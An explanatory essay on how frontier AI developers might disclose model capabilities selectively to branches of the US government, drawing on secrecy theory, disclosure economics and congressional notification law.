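# Telling one branch of government about frontier AI capabilities and not the rest

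## The parts of a government and what each can be told

Selective disclosure of AI capabilities means telling some parts of a government, but not others, what an AI system can do. The information usually comes from a frontier developer, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind that builds AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A government is made up of bodies with their own staffs and powers. In the United States, for example, the president's chief of staff can learn something about a new model that the senators who vote on the AI research budget never hear.

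### How a company comes to know first

A developer learns what a model can do largely by using it, and staff usually start using a model well before customers can. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment, which it defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. The gap was shorter for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to its *System Card* (2026), an early version went into internal use on February 24. Anthropic published the card six weeks later, on April 7.

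More can happen in six weeks than before, because the models now do research. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites the company's own figures that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February. Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task when it completes most of the task from a general instruction while people supervise. Thibault Sottiaux, who heads OpenAI's coding product Codex, wrote in September that the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that it had moved some plans forward by six months (quoted in *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty, 2026).

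Stix and colleagues give two reasons why a developer might lengthen the gap or never close it. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest labour, and turning hundreds of them into the equivalent of tens of millions might benefit the company more than selling licences. Selling the model would also let competitors use it for their own research. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable models internal, and only 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures against keeping models internal, including the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting. One expected companies to keep their strongest models and sell cheaper ones trained to imitate them.

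Twenty people is a small sample, and the historical record does little to make up for that. Outsiders learned of the gaps described above because each one ended in an announcement. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company can also use a model in-house for the model's whole lifetime. There may then be no announcement from which to measure a gap.

Releasing a model does not give outsiders the same access as the company either. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes two differences. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or alter production systems, which a public chatbot cannot do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a wider definition than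 Apollo's. It counts any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can buy the same model. The two definitions give the same result for models that outsiders cannot get at all.

The number of insiders varies too. Stix and colleagues describe access for the whole company, for selected teams, or for a few leaders, in the extreme case only the chief executive. They say the selected teams might include government partners, so some officials may be using a model while most of the company's staff are not.

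The gap has become a political issue. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, published in December 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed that no developer should use a model to build its successor until the public has had that model for at least 90 days. He offered this as an amendment to a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive had suggested.

### The recipients and their powers

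The White House chief of staff, who runs no agency, gets power from deciding what reaches the president and how soon. A president can act on a private briefing within days by calling the agencies together, signing an executive order or moving money within limits Congress has set.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified government networks, has a classified budget and its own technical staff, so it can study a model or pay for access to one. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, its director also makes the final decision on which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities (Mayer Brown, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing of models.

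Civilian agencies have narrower jobs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the Treasury, the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency among the offices with duties under the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models most regularly. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That month CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were still in effect on updated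 terms. CAISI can measure a model and suggest improvements, but it cannot stop a release. Evaluators from other agencies may take part in its tests, so it can share what it learns with them.

Congress writes statutes and appropriates money, and a company could inform it at several levels. Party leaders decide what comes to a vote. The president may tell only eight legislators, known as the Gang of Eight, about a covert action. They are the leaders of both parties in the House and Senate and the senior member of each party on the two intelligence committees. Committees hold hearings, issue subpoenas and draft the bills that fund agencies. Ordinary members can propose and vote on bills and amendments, and they vote on funding even if no one has explained what it is for.

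Courts can order a company or an agency to produce documents and can stop unlawful conduct, but only after someone brings a case, and people will not sue over a program they do not suspect exists.

State governments can pass their own laws, investigate and sue. California's SB 53 already requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries of those assessments. As Charnock and colleagues observe, the statute does not specify what information a developer should give about internal deployments, so a company could file its summaries on time and still leave readers unsure what the model does. The public can vote, protest and buy from other companies.

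The executive branch can act quickly and quietly on a private briefing. But new statutes and court judgments mostly require open proceedings, which are likely to make the information from the briefing public.

### Existence, measured ability and use

"Telling the government about a model" can mean at least three things. A company can disclose that a system exists. It can disclose measurements of what the system can do, such as its score on a named test or the share of research tasks it completes. Or it can let the recipient use the system.

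Knowledge that a model exists, its test results and access to it can each be shared separately. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced the model publicly and published detailed test results, but it restricted use to a limited set of partners who maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Government organisations were among the outside testers. In CAISI's work on unreleased models, developers frequently give the agency versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so its evaluators can both run and measure the models, while NIST gave the public a count of evaluations but did not name the unreleased models.

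Access to a model can also extend to organizations that cannot see its test results. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to make cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate", available to state and local authorities and to operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. The test for whether a model is covered is classified, so a hospital could run a covered model without seeing its score.

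How far a recipient has to trust the company depends on what it has been given. Someone who knows only that a model exists can ask questions. Someone with test results can plan a budget or draft a rule, but if the company ran the tests, those plans rely on its word. A recipient with hands-on access can check the company's claims, provided it has the staff. For example, a CAISI evaluator with access to the model could discover errors in the company's slides that a chief of staff with only the slides could not.

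Measuring an internal model well requires much more than a benchmark score. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how internal models differ from public ones, what share of computing power goes to running them, how long they work without human steering, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive detail. This is also selective disclosure, but the different levels of access are open knowledge, so every recipient knows there is something to ask about.

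### Deep and shallow secrets

In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished, for private disputes, between shallow secrets, where a person knows that someone is withholding a fact, and deep secrets, where she suspects nothing. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance, but not what the boss said there, faces a shallow secret. She can ask about it, complain or decide that it is not worth the trouble. She can do none of these if the secret is deep and she has no idea that the meeting took place.

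Pozen (2010), in the law review article *Deep Secrecy*, applied the idea to governments and found that it had to be changed. A state has many people who keep secrets and many who don't know them, and the same secret may be deep to one group and shallow to another. Pozen therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it in four ways.

The first thing that matters is how many people know, since a wider circle means more chances of a leak and more clues from which outsiders can guess the secret. It also matters what kinds of people know, because adding a few people with different training and loyalties can change the outcome more than adding many who are alike. Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. At first only the agency's leadership and a few White House officials know, and they have similar training and loyalties. If several Justice Department lawyers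 then learn of the plan, they may try to have it called off, because their main charge is to enforce the law.

The third measure is how much people know. Pozen gives weight here to public notice. If the rules for classifying documents are published, each classified document is a slightly less deep secret, because citizens at least know the process that produced it. The last measure is when people find out. Disclosure matters most while a policy can still be changed. If the public hears of the assassination the day after it happens, the plot was still a deep secret while it could have been stopped.

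In Pozen's account, a secret is deepest when a small group of similarly placed officials hides its existence from the public and from other officials, who therefore cannot check or influence what the group does. A program that the executive discloses to the other branches but not to the public falls somewhere between deep and shallow. Pozen expects the deepest secrets to arise in the executive branch, because Congress and the courts do most of their work in public and Congress contains rival parties with an incentive to expose each other.

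Pozen wrote about state secrets, and a company's unreleased model is only a business secret until officials learn of it and keep it to themselves. A secret's depth also depends on how broadly one describes it, which Pozen calls the problem of specification. For example, everybody who follows the industry knows that AI companies use their own models for research, but perhaps nobody outside a particular company suspects that its model now does most of the research. Pozen allows that some deep secrets may be benign and some shallow ones highly objectionable, so depth does not settle whether a secret is justified.

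### The disclosure table

Suppose Company A, an invented frontier developer, has a model that automates most of its AI research. That would be at least about double the share that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026. In January, Company A tells only the White House chief of staff and the director of the NSA. It tells them that the model exists and what share of the research it does, but neither official gets to use the model. The disclosure table below has a row for each recipient, and its last column lists what that recipient could do if it knew, whether or not it does know.

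| Recipient | What Company A told it | When | What it could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House chief of staff | The model exists and does most of the company's AI research | January | Brief the president, convene agencies, prepare an executive order |
| NSA director | The same | January | Assess the security risk, spend from a classified budget, ask for access |
| CAISI | Nothing | Not yet | Test the model, share results with other agencies |
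| Congressional leaders | Nothing | Not yet | Question the White House, schedule a vote |
| Congressional committees | Nothing | Not yet | Hold hearings, subpoena records, draft laws and budgets |
| Ordinary members of Congress | Nothing | Not yet | Propose bills and amendments, vote |
| Courts | Nothing | Not yet | Order disclosure and give judgment, once someone sues |
| State governments | Nothing | Not yet | Legislate, investigate, sue |
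| The public | Nothing | Not yet | Vote, protest, sue |

By Pozen's measures, this secret is near the deep end of the scale. In government, only two officials and whichever aides they bring in know it. Both officials work in the executive branch, and the president can dismiss them. The other seven recipients have no indication that there is anything to ask about. The table covers only the state, so it has no row for Company A's employees, but they also affect the secret's depth. If the whole company uses the model, many more people could reveal the secret than if only its leaders use it.

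The harm from delay depends on what gets decided in the meantime. The president's budget proposal is due in early February, and the government's fiscal year starts on October 1. If Company A briefs Congress in March, committees can still take the model into account when they write the year's spending bills. If it waits until November and Congress has kept to its timetable, the committees will have finished those bills without knowing about the model.

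Pozen gives no formula for combining the measures, and simply counting the people informed can mislead. Company A could brief a hundred NSA analysts without changing the entry in any of the seven uninformed rows. A single public sentence saying that the company runs an internal model far stronger than anything on sale would change all seven, even without figures. Reporters would then know what to ask, and a committee would know what to subpoena.

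## Why a developer might tell one part of the state

Company A's two recipients, the chief of staff and the NSA director, can each help the company within weeks without a vote in Congress. The officials also gain from the arrangement. Economists have modeled when someone with private information will share it with one audience and hide it from another. Their models help show when these gains are large enough to keep everyone else uninformed.

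### What the company wants

Anyone who copies a frontier model's files gets the capability without paying for the research. A developer might tell the NSA about a model to get help preventing such theft. Unlike a congressional committee, the NSA studies the foreign intelligence services most likely to try it, and can warn a few of the developer's cleared employees about a particular threat.

Another reason is money, since an official who has seen a model work is more likely to buy it than one who has only read the press release. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the White House and AI companies were discussing secret safety measures, and that the companies were also pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts.

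A company that wants to release a model on schedule also has reason to brief its reviewers early. Review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, but officials surprised by a launch can still cause problems for the company, for example by holding up a contract or asking the president for a stricter order.

A developer might also tell only the executive branch for political reasons. The president can veto a bill, and officials decide how strictly to enforce a rule, so a friendly administration can protect a company from a hostile regulator or party. Officials can also assure a company that its actions are lawful, as they did for telecommunications companies that helped with secret surveillance. Briefing a congressional committee is politically riskier because committees include both parties, and the news may reach members who want to regulate the company.

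### What the official wants

Two people can agree on a response in an afternoon, but each additional office can slow the decision because it brings its own lawyers and view of the risk, and may want a say. Whoever learns of a model first can also frame the choices that reach the president. Competition for that position was visible in 2026. The NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to the official in DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre reporting informally to a White House office.

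Such rivalry predates AI. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's *Chairman's Foreword* to the 1997 report of a commission on government secrecy describes the government as a market in which an organisation gives up a secret only in exchange for something, often another secret. His main example is VENONA, the US Army project that decoded Soviet messages about espionage. From 1948 the Army passed the results to the FBI, which kept most of them in its director's vault. Neither told the CIA until 1952, apparently because the messages showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the CIA's wartime predecessor. President Truman may never have known about the project. The Soviet Union learned of it from an American cipher clerk in 1948.

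The Army and the FBI were cautious because they feared that the CIA might leak. The same fear can stop officials from writing things down. In the 1990s the Clinton administration decided not to object to arms shipments to Bosnia through Croatia, and nobody put the decision in writing. The Deputy Secretary of State later told a Senate committee that "what goes down on paper is more likely to come out in public". An official with this worry would want Company A to give its briefing orally, with few people in the room.

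Some of these motives are respectable, and keeping a dangerous capability secret may also serve the public interest. But an official who wants to protect the country and one who wants to outmanoeuvre another agency may both ask the company to tell nobody else.

### One claim, two audiences

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, asked why people make some claims in public and others in private. Their model has a sender who knows a fact and two receivers who do not. The sender makes a claim, and each receiver then chooses an action that affects both herself and the sender. The claims are "cheap talk", meaning the sender gives up nothing to make them, nobody can verify them and they bind nobody. A receiver can believe such a claim only if the sender has nothing to gain by lying.

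Suppose that Company A's capability is either high or low, and only the company knows which. If the executive branch is convinced that the capability is high, it provides help worth +3 to a high-capability company but −1 to a low-capability company that overclaimed, perhaps because officials then expect work that it cannot do. If Congress is convinced, it imposes rules worth −4 to either type of company. Neither branch acts unless convinced, so a company that says nothing gets 0.

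| What the company does | High-capability company | Low-capability company |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Claims high capability to the executive only | +3 | −1 |
| Claims high capability in public, rules cost 4 | −1 | −5 |
| Claims high capability in public, rules cost 2 | +1 | −3 |

Both kinds of company do best by being honest when they talk privately with the executive. The high-capability company gains 3 by claiming high capability, and the low-capability company would lose 1 by making the same claim, so the executive can believe the claim without testing anything. If a company makes the claim in public, Congress hears it too, which leaves the company 4 worse off. The high-capability company would end up with 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than saying nothing, and the low-capability company would end up with −1 − 4 = −5, so neither makes the claim in public.

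Talking privately with Congress would not help legislators either. Both kinds of company want Congress to think their capability is low, so both would deny that it is high, and Congress would learn nothing from the denial.

Farrell and Gibbons call this result subversion, because the second audience's presence prevents communication that would have worked with the first alone. They suggest that heads of state at a summit might likewise only posture if they had to negotiate entirely in public. When there is subversion, they expect the sender to tell one audience privately and leave the other with whatever it already believed.

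If the cost of the rules falls to 2, a high-capability company that speaks in public gets 3 − 2 = +1, which beats silence. A low-capability company that copied it would get −1 − 2 = −3, so it keeps quiet. Public disclosure is now both worthwhile and credible, and Congress learns the truth from a company that would never have told the truth to Congress alone. The executive's presence in the audience makes the company truthful, an effect that Farrell and Gibbons call one-sided discipline.

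Their general condition adds up what a company gains from honesty with each audience. If the rules cost c, honesty in public is worth 3 − c to the high-capability company and 1 + c to the low-capability one. Public claims are credible as long as neither sum is negative, which here means c is at most 3. Legislators therefore have some influence over what they hear. Congress can learn about a capability if companies expect rules costing less than 3, but not if they expect rules costing 4. This is a problem when the capability calls for strict rules.

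Even with cheaper rules, the company would prefer a private meeting, which is worth 3 to it, to a public statement, which is worth only 1. It would tell the executive alone if it could choose its audience and trust the executive to keep quiet.

The example also assumes that a low-capability company loses by exaggerating. Suppose instead that it gains 1, because it wins a contract before anyone checks. Every company will then claim high capability to the executive in private, so the claim will carry no information. If a public claim leads to rules that reduce a company's payoff by 2, the high-capability company still gains 1 by making it, but the low-capability one loses 1, so in this case only a public claim is credible. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a firm that wants bond raters to think it is doing well and its union to think it is doing badly. An official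 who relies on private briefings should therefore find out what the company would lose by exaggerating. The company is likely to lose more if the official's staff can test the model themselves.

The basic idea has some experimental support. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play games of this kind in a laboratory and found clear evidence that adding another audience changed how senders communicated. Senders also conveyed more in games where the theory allows honest communication than in games where it predicts that messages will carry no information.

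### Why silence gives nothing away

If only high-capability companies have anything to hide, perhaps Congress should take silence as a sign of high capability. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) worked out this argument for a salesman who can withhold data about a product but cannot misreport it. Buyers assume the worst about anything he leaves out, so he does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling.

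Evidence that a model is strong can bring its developer stricter regulation. Suppose Congress knows that every developer has a verified test score from 1 (the weakest) to 5, with each score equally likely, and it sets stricter rules when it expects a higher score. If every developer stays silent, Congress expects a 3, so developers with a 1 or a 2 publish their scores to get milder rules. Those still silent now average 4, so developers with a 3 publish too. That raises the average to 4.5, which gives developers with a 4 a reason to publish. Only developers with a 5 stay silent, so Congress can infer their score from their silence.

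Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect concealment, in effect by checking a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom saw this as an extreme assumption and suggested a way to relax it, but did not pursue the idea.

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) wanted to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the firm's future earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to disclose, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for managers with no news.

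Suppose now that a score of 1 in the example means a developer has no model beyond those on sale, and that it can't prove this. Congress thinks this is 90% likely and divides the other 10% equally among scores of 2 to 5. If every developer keeps quiet, Congress expects a score of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 1.25. Even a developer with a score of 2 would look more dangerous if it published, so nobody publishes.

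Suppose instead that Congress thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden model. It expects 2.25 from a silent developer, so a developer with a 2 does better to publish. Developers with a 3, 4 or 5 still keep quiet, because once the 2s are published, Congress expects only about 2.3 from those who say nothing. Moderate suspicion therefore reveals only the weakest hidden models.

Company A can withhold information even more easily, because Congress does not suspect a hidden model, and the company's silence in January looks the same as its silence in any other month. Information from other sources may prompt a company to disclose more. In *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023) found in a stock market model that public information can increase voluntary disclosure by managers.

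### How many people can know

Both sides' wish to keep the group small makes sense, because each additional person makes a leak more likely. If each of n people independently has a probability p of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.5%, that chance is about 5% for 10 people and about 63% for 200. Over five years, the chance for the same 10 people rises to about 22%.

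The 0.5% figure is only an illustration. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) used the same expression to test conspiracy theories and estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed. The lowest estimate, for the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, was about 4 in a million per person per year. The highest, for a scandal over unreliable forensic work at the FBI, was about 2.5 in 10,000. At that higher rate, a secret shared by 200 people would have only about a 5% chance of leaking in a year.

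Grimes set these estimates low on purpose. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 NSA staff as knowing the secret, although probably far fewer did. But he used only secrets that came out, which could make p look too high. The estimates aren't reliable for a handful of senior officials, so the formula is more useful for comparing groups of different sizes than for predicting a leak.

The company's own staff also belong in n. If 300 employees already know, the chance of a leak within a year is about 78% at p = 0.5%, and telling ten officials raises it only to 79%. Company A gains little secrecy by carefully choosing which officials to tell if most of its engineers use the model every day.

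Some officials are more likely to leak than others. In *The Leaky Leviathan*, Pozen (2013) cites a survey from the mid-1980s in which 42% of the senior officials who replied said that they had leaked to the press at least once. He reports that leaking is far more common at the top, because senior officials deal with reporters regularly, while career staff have little to gain and much to lose. Executive officials often blame Congress for leaks. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986 and attributed 9% of them to Congress. The committee was judging its own institution, but its figure gives little reason to think that secrets are safer with the executive.

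A White House chief of staff might be a riskier recipient than a room of analysts. If one person in a group of ten has a 20% chance of leaking and the others have a 0.5% chance each, the chance of a leak is about 24%, compared with about 5% if all ten have a 0.5% chance.

The assumption that people leak independently of one another also fails, because an unpopular decision can anger everyone who knows about it at once, and one leak can provoke another. In the same survey, according to TIME, 78% gave countering false or misleading information as their reason for leaking. Shared motives like these make leaks cluster. Two hundred people who all support a policy may keep it secret for longer than the formula predicts, while ten who have quarrelled over it may leak it within a month.

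Leaks also affect the choice between a private meeting and a public statement. If the cost of the rules stays at 2 and Congress adds a penalty of 2 when it learns from a leak that the company hid its model, the private meeting is worth 3 minus four times the chance of a leak. At p = 0.5%, it is worth about 2.8 if ten people know and about 0.5 if 200 know, while telling everyone is worth 1. The company does better to go public if 139 or more people know.

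### Subpoenas, long relationships and officials who talk

In these models, a company can always say nothing. In reality, a congressional committee can subpoena its records, and lying to Congress is a crime, so a company that is asked directly may be worse off staying silent than telling the truth. Congress may also offer benefits, such as research money or protection from lawsuits. A company that expected to gain as much from Congress as from the executive would have far less reason to tell one and not the other.

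Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, but Company A will have to deal with the same institutions for years. Legislators who discover that it withheld information from them may write harsher rules or doubt its next test results. If the other party wins the White House, its appointees may find a record of the briefing. Repeated dealings can also strengthen the private channel, since an official can reward a company that keeps quiet and stop helping one that goes to Congress.

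In the model, neither audience also cares what the other knows or does. A chief of staff may well care, because once Congress knows he was briefed, it can ask why he did nothing about it. Farrell and Gibbons mention in a footnote that a receiver in this position might prefer others to think she is uninformed. They also leave open what a listener should conclude when a sender tells her privately something it could have said publicly. A careful official would at least ask which other audience the company is worried about, and why.

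Finally, the company cannot be sure that a private statement will stay with the person who heard it. In the market Moynihan described, officials can trade news of Company A's model. The chief of staff might give it to the Treasury in return for support on another matter, or the NSA director might share it with friendly members of an intelligence committee when the agency wants more money. Some members of Congress could then learn about the model without the company having any say in which members were told or what they heard.

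## How secrets are lawfully kept from legislators and judges

An official who hears about Company A's model can trade that information for something else, but no general law requires him to share it with Congress. Nearly all of the many U.S. rules about informing legislators apply to things the government does, such as running an operation or paying for a program. They usually don't cover listening to a company describe its own product, so Company A's secret could last for months without anyone breaking the law.

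### The duty to inform the intelligence committees

The broadest rule, in the U.S. Code's *General congressional oversight provisions* (50 U.S.C. 3091), requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones still being planned. An activity can begin without the committees' approval.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* (section 3092) puts a similar duty on the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency involved in intelligence. The duty covers activities that others carry out "for or on behalf of" an agency, so the NSA cannot avoid reporting by having a company do the work. Either committee can also request material about an intelligence activity, including its legal basis.

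Agencies owe this second duty only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources, methods and similar matters. Officials can use the phrase to justify saying less or telling fewer people, but section 3091 bars them from withholding information on the ground that the committees have no right to classified information.

Each intelligence agency also decides which of its own activities are reportable, and generally has 14 days from that decision to notify the committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The governing directive's examples of reportable activities include new collection techniques that differ significantly from earlier ones, and intelligence activities likely to have a major impact on national security interests.

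Company A's January meeting with the NSA director probably falls outside these rules. Section 3091 does not define "intelligence activities", except to include covert action and financial intelligence, and hearing a voluntary briefing about a commercial model is not intelligence work in the ordinary sense. A committee lawyer could argue that the NSA's later analysis of the model counts as an intelligence activity, but the NSA would be the first to decide whether it does. The case for reporting is much stronger if the agency starts using the model to sort intercepted messages or find weaknesses in foreign networks.

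Even then, only a few legislators might hear of it. For sensitive activities other than covert action, the executive sometimes briefs only the chair and the senior minority member of each intelligence committee, a group known as the Four Corners. According to the Congressional Research Service, these briefings may be oral, no statute requires them, and the committees have reportedly accepted the practice.

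### Covert action and the Gang of Eight

A covert action is a government activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the US role. An example would be the White House using Company A's model to run thousands of fake local commentators in another country's election. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* (section 3093), the president would first have to sign a written "finding" that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president can decide first and put the finding in writing within 48 hours, but a finding cannot approve an action already taken.

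The finding must also state whether any outside party other than a government contractor will play a significant part. A company's role might therefore go unmentioned if it was working under contract, but not if it volunteered its model.

The president normally reports a covert action finding to both intelligence committees before the action starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests" he can report it only to the Gang of Eight, giving written reasons. Every 180 days he must either let the other committee members see the finding or explain again why he will not, and the statute does not limit how many times he can renew the restriction. He can also give no advance notice, provided he later explains the delay and informs the committees "in a timely fashion," which the statute does not define as a number of days.

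A 2010 amendment also requires the president to tell the other committee members that a restricted finding exists and to describe it in general terms, which makes it what Pozen calls a shallow secret for them. The president must record which members received the finding and when, which would fill in two columns of a disclosure table.

Many secret operations are not legally covert actions, because the definition excludes intelligence collection, traditional military activities and ordinary law enforcement. In 2018 Congress classed clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activities, partly to free the Pentagon from the covert action rules. If the military used Company A's model to break into a foreign network, it would therefore notify the armed services and appropriations committees, within 48 hours for the most sensitive operations and in quarterly briefings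 for others. Which legislators learn about a model can depend on which agency uses it and for what.

### Special access programs and money

For some Pentagon projects, an ordinary clearance is not enough, and only people on an approved list may know the details. Under 10 U.S.C. 119, the Pentagon may not start one of these special access programs until it has notified the defense committees and waited 30 days. The defense committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and the appropriations subcommittees on defense. The law also required annual reports on each program's purpose and cost, but an editors' note in the U.S. Code lists that requirement as having ended on December 31, 2021.

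If the Secretary of Defense decides that including some information in a report would harm national security, he can leave it out and give it only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. With three bodies in each chamber, at most 12 people receive it. The statute doesn't specify the form of this notice, and for "waived" programs it has often been oral. After an oral briefing, a legislator has no document to reread when the budget comes up or to give her successor.

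Congress has since tried to close some gaps. A 2021 amendment to the U.S. Code's *Programs managed under alternative compensatory control measures* (10 U.S.C. 119a) bars the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence from limiting the defense committees' access to classified programs within their jurisdiction. The U.S. Code's *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* (50 U.S.C. 3348a), enacted in March 2022, applies to any secret program "anywhere in the Federal Government" that no other notification law covers, including one set up at the president's direction. The four party leaders in the two chambers must receive notice 30 days before such a program starts and a briefing before it spends any money.

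That last rule could apply to the White House chief of staff. If he only listened to Company A, he would not have to tell Congress anything. But if he then set up a secret White House team to apply the model to government work, the four leaders would have to be told, unless his lawyers concluded that the team was not a "program".

| What happens with Company A's model | Who in Congress must hear | When |
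|---|---|---|
| The company briefs the chief of staff and the NSA director | Nobody | Never |
| The NSA makes significant use of it for intelligence | The intelligence committees, or in practice the Four Corners | Within 14 days of the NSA deciding that the use is reportable |
| The president approves a covert action that uses it | The intelligence committees, or the Gang of Eight | Normally before the action starts |
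| The Pentagon builds a special access program around it | The defense committees, with some details only for their senior members | 30 days before the program starts |
| The White House starts its own secret program | The four party leaders | 30 days before the program starts, with a briefing before any spending |

A classified contract does not have its own row because signing one triggers no separate notice, though funding it may. An intelligence agency can spend appropriated funds on an activity only if Congress specifically authorised them for it, with a few exceptions. One exception lets the agency shift money from another activity to a higher-priority need, but it must notify the committees. If the NSA already had a budget line for AI tools, it might pay Company A from that line without telling Congress anything new, but it would have to notify the committees if it took the money from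 a satellite project. If Company A wanted more money than any existing budget could cover, someone would have to ask Congress for it, and probably explain why.

### Who controls classified information

The case usually cited for presidential control of secrets is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job at a nuclear submarine base after the Navy denied him a security clearance, citing his criminal record and past drinking problems. The Supreme Court decided that a federal employment board could not review that denial. The opinion went further than the dispute required, stating that the president's authority to classify information and control access to it comes primarily from his constitutional role as commander in chief and exists without any grant from Congress.

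Executive officials have often cited *Egan* for the idea that the president alone decides who may see a secret. Louis Fisher of the Law Library of Congress reviewed its treatment in more than 180 judicial decisions, and the Federation of American Scientists (2009) summarised his conclusion that it recognises no such exclusive power. Fisher's reading fits the case better, because the Court wrote that judges are reluctant to intrude on national security matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Congress has done so in the notification laws above. But Fisher's reading does not help a legislator much in practice, because the executive holds the documents and she still has to make it hand them over.

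Company A's own information is harder to classify than the NSA's. Under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A model that a company built with private money does not obviously meet that test. The NSA's assessment of the model does, as would any work the company did for the NSA under a classified contract.

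In January, classification does not stop Company A from telling anyone about its own model. Its chief executive could brief a Senate committee the next morning. The officials have less freedom, because a federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authorisation may be committing a crime even if nothing is classified. Once the company's staff sign secrecy agreements for a government contract, they cannot discuss the classified part of the work. A company that wants to be able to tell Congress should consider this before it signs the contract.

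### What a briefed legislator can do

Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their aides do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), each House member may have two cleared personal aides, but neither can have access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers most intelligence sources and methods. A House member who learned the NSA's view of Company A's model might therefore have nobody in her own office to discuss it with.

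House members swear an oath not to disclose classified information except as the House allows. Senators take no such oath, but Senate rules restrict them too, and the ethics committees of both chambers can investigate leaks. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in a 1971 subcommittee hearing. A member who did the same could still lose her committee seat or be expelled by her colleagues.

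Each intelligence committee can also vote to publish a secret, and if the president objects, the full chamber decides. A member of the Gang of Eight who is the only one on her side who knows about a program cannot easily start this process, because she would first have to tell her colleagues what they were voting on.

Access also depends on committee chairs. A House member who is not on the intelligence committee has to ask its chair for access, and the chair consults the senior minority member before deciding. The committee can give the member full access, partial access, a briefing or nothing, and it decides whether the member may take notes or bring a cleared aide. It can also limit access at the executive's request. The House Armed Services Committee's rules, by contrast, let any House member with a need to know review its classified material on request.

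A briefed legislator can still question officials in closed session, write to the president, or try to cut the money in the secret part of a budget bill. If Congress denies funds for an intelligence activity, an agency cannot lawfully pay for it from another account. But most of these steps require support from people who have not been briefed. The leaders who were told about secret telephone surveillance after 2001 had the same problem.

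### Why cases rarely reach a judge

A federal court can act only once someone sues, and the plaintiff must have "standing", which means she has suffered or is about to suffer a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy.

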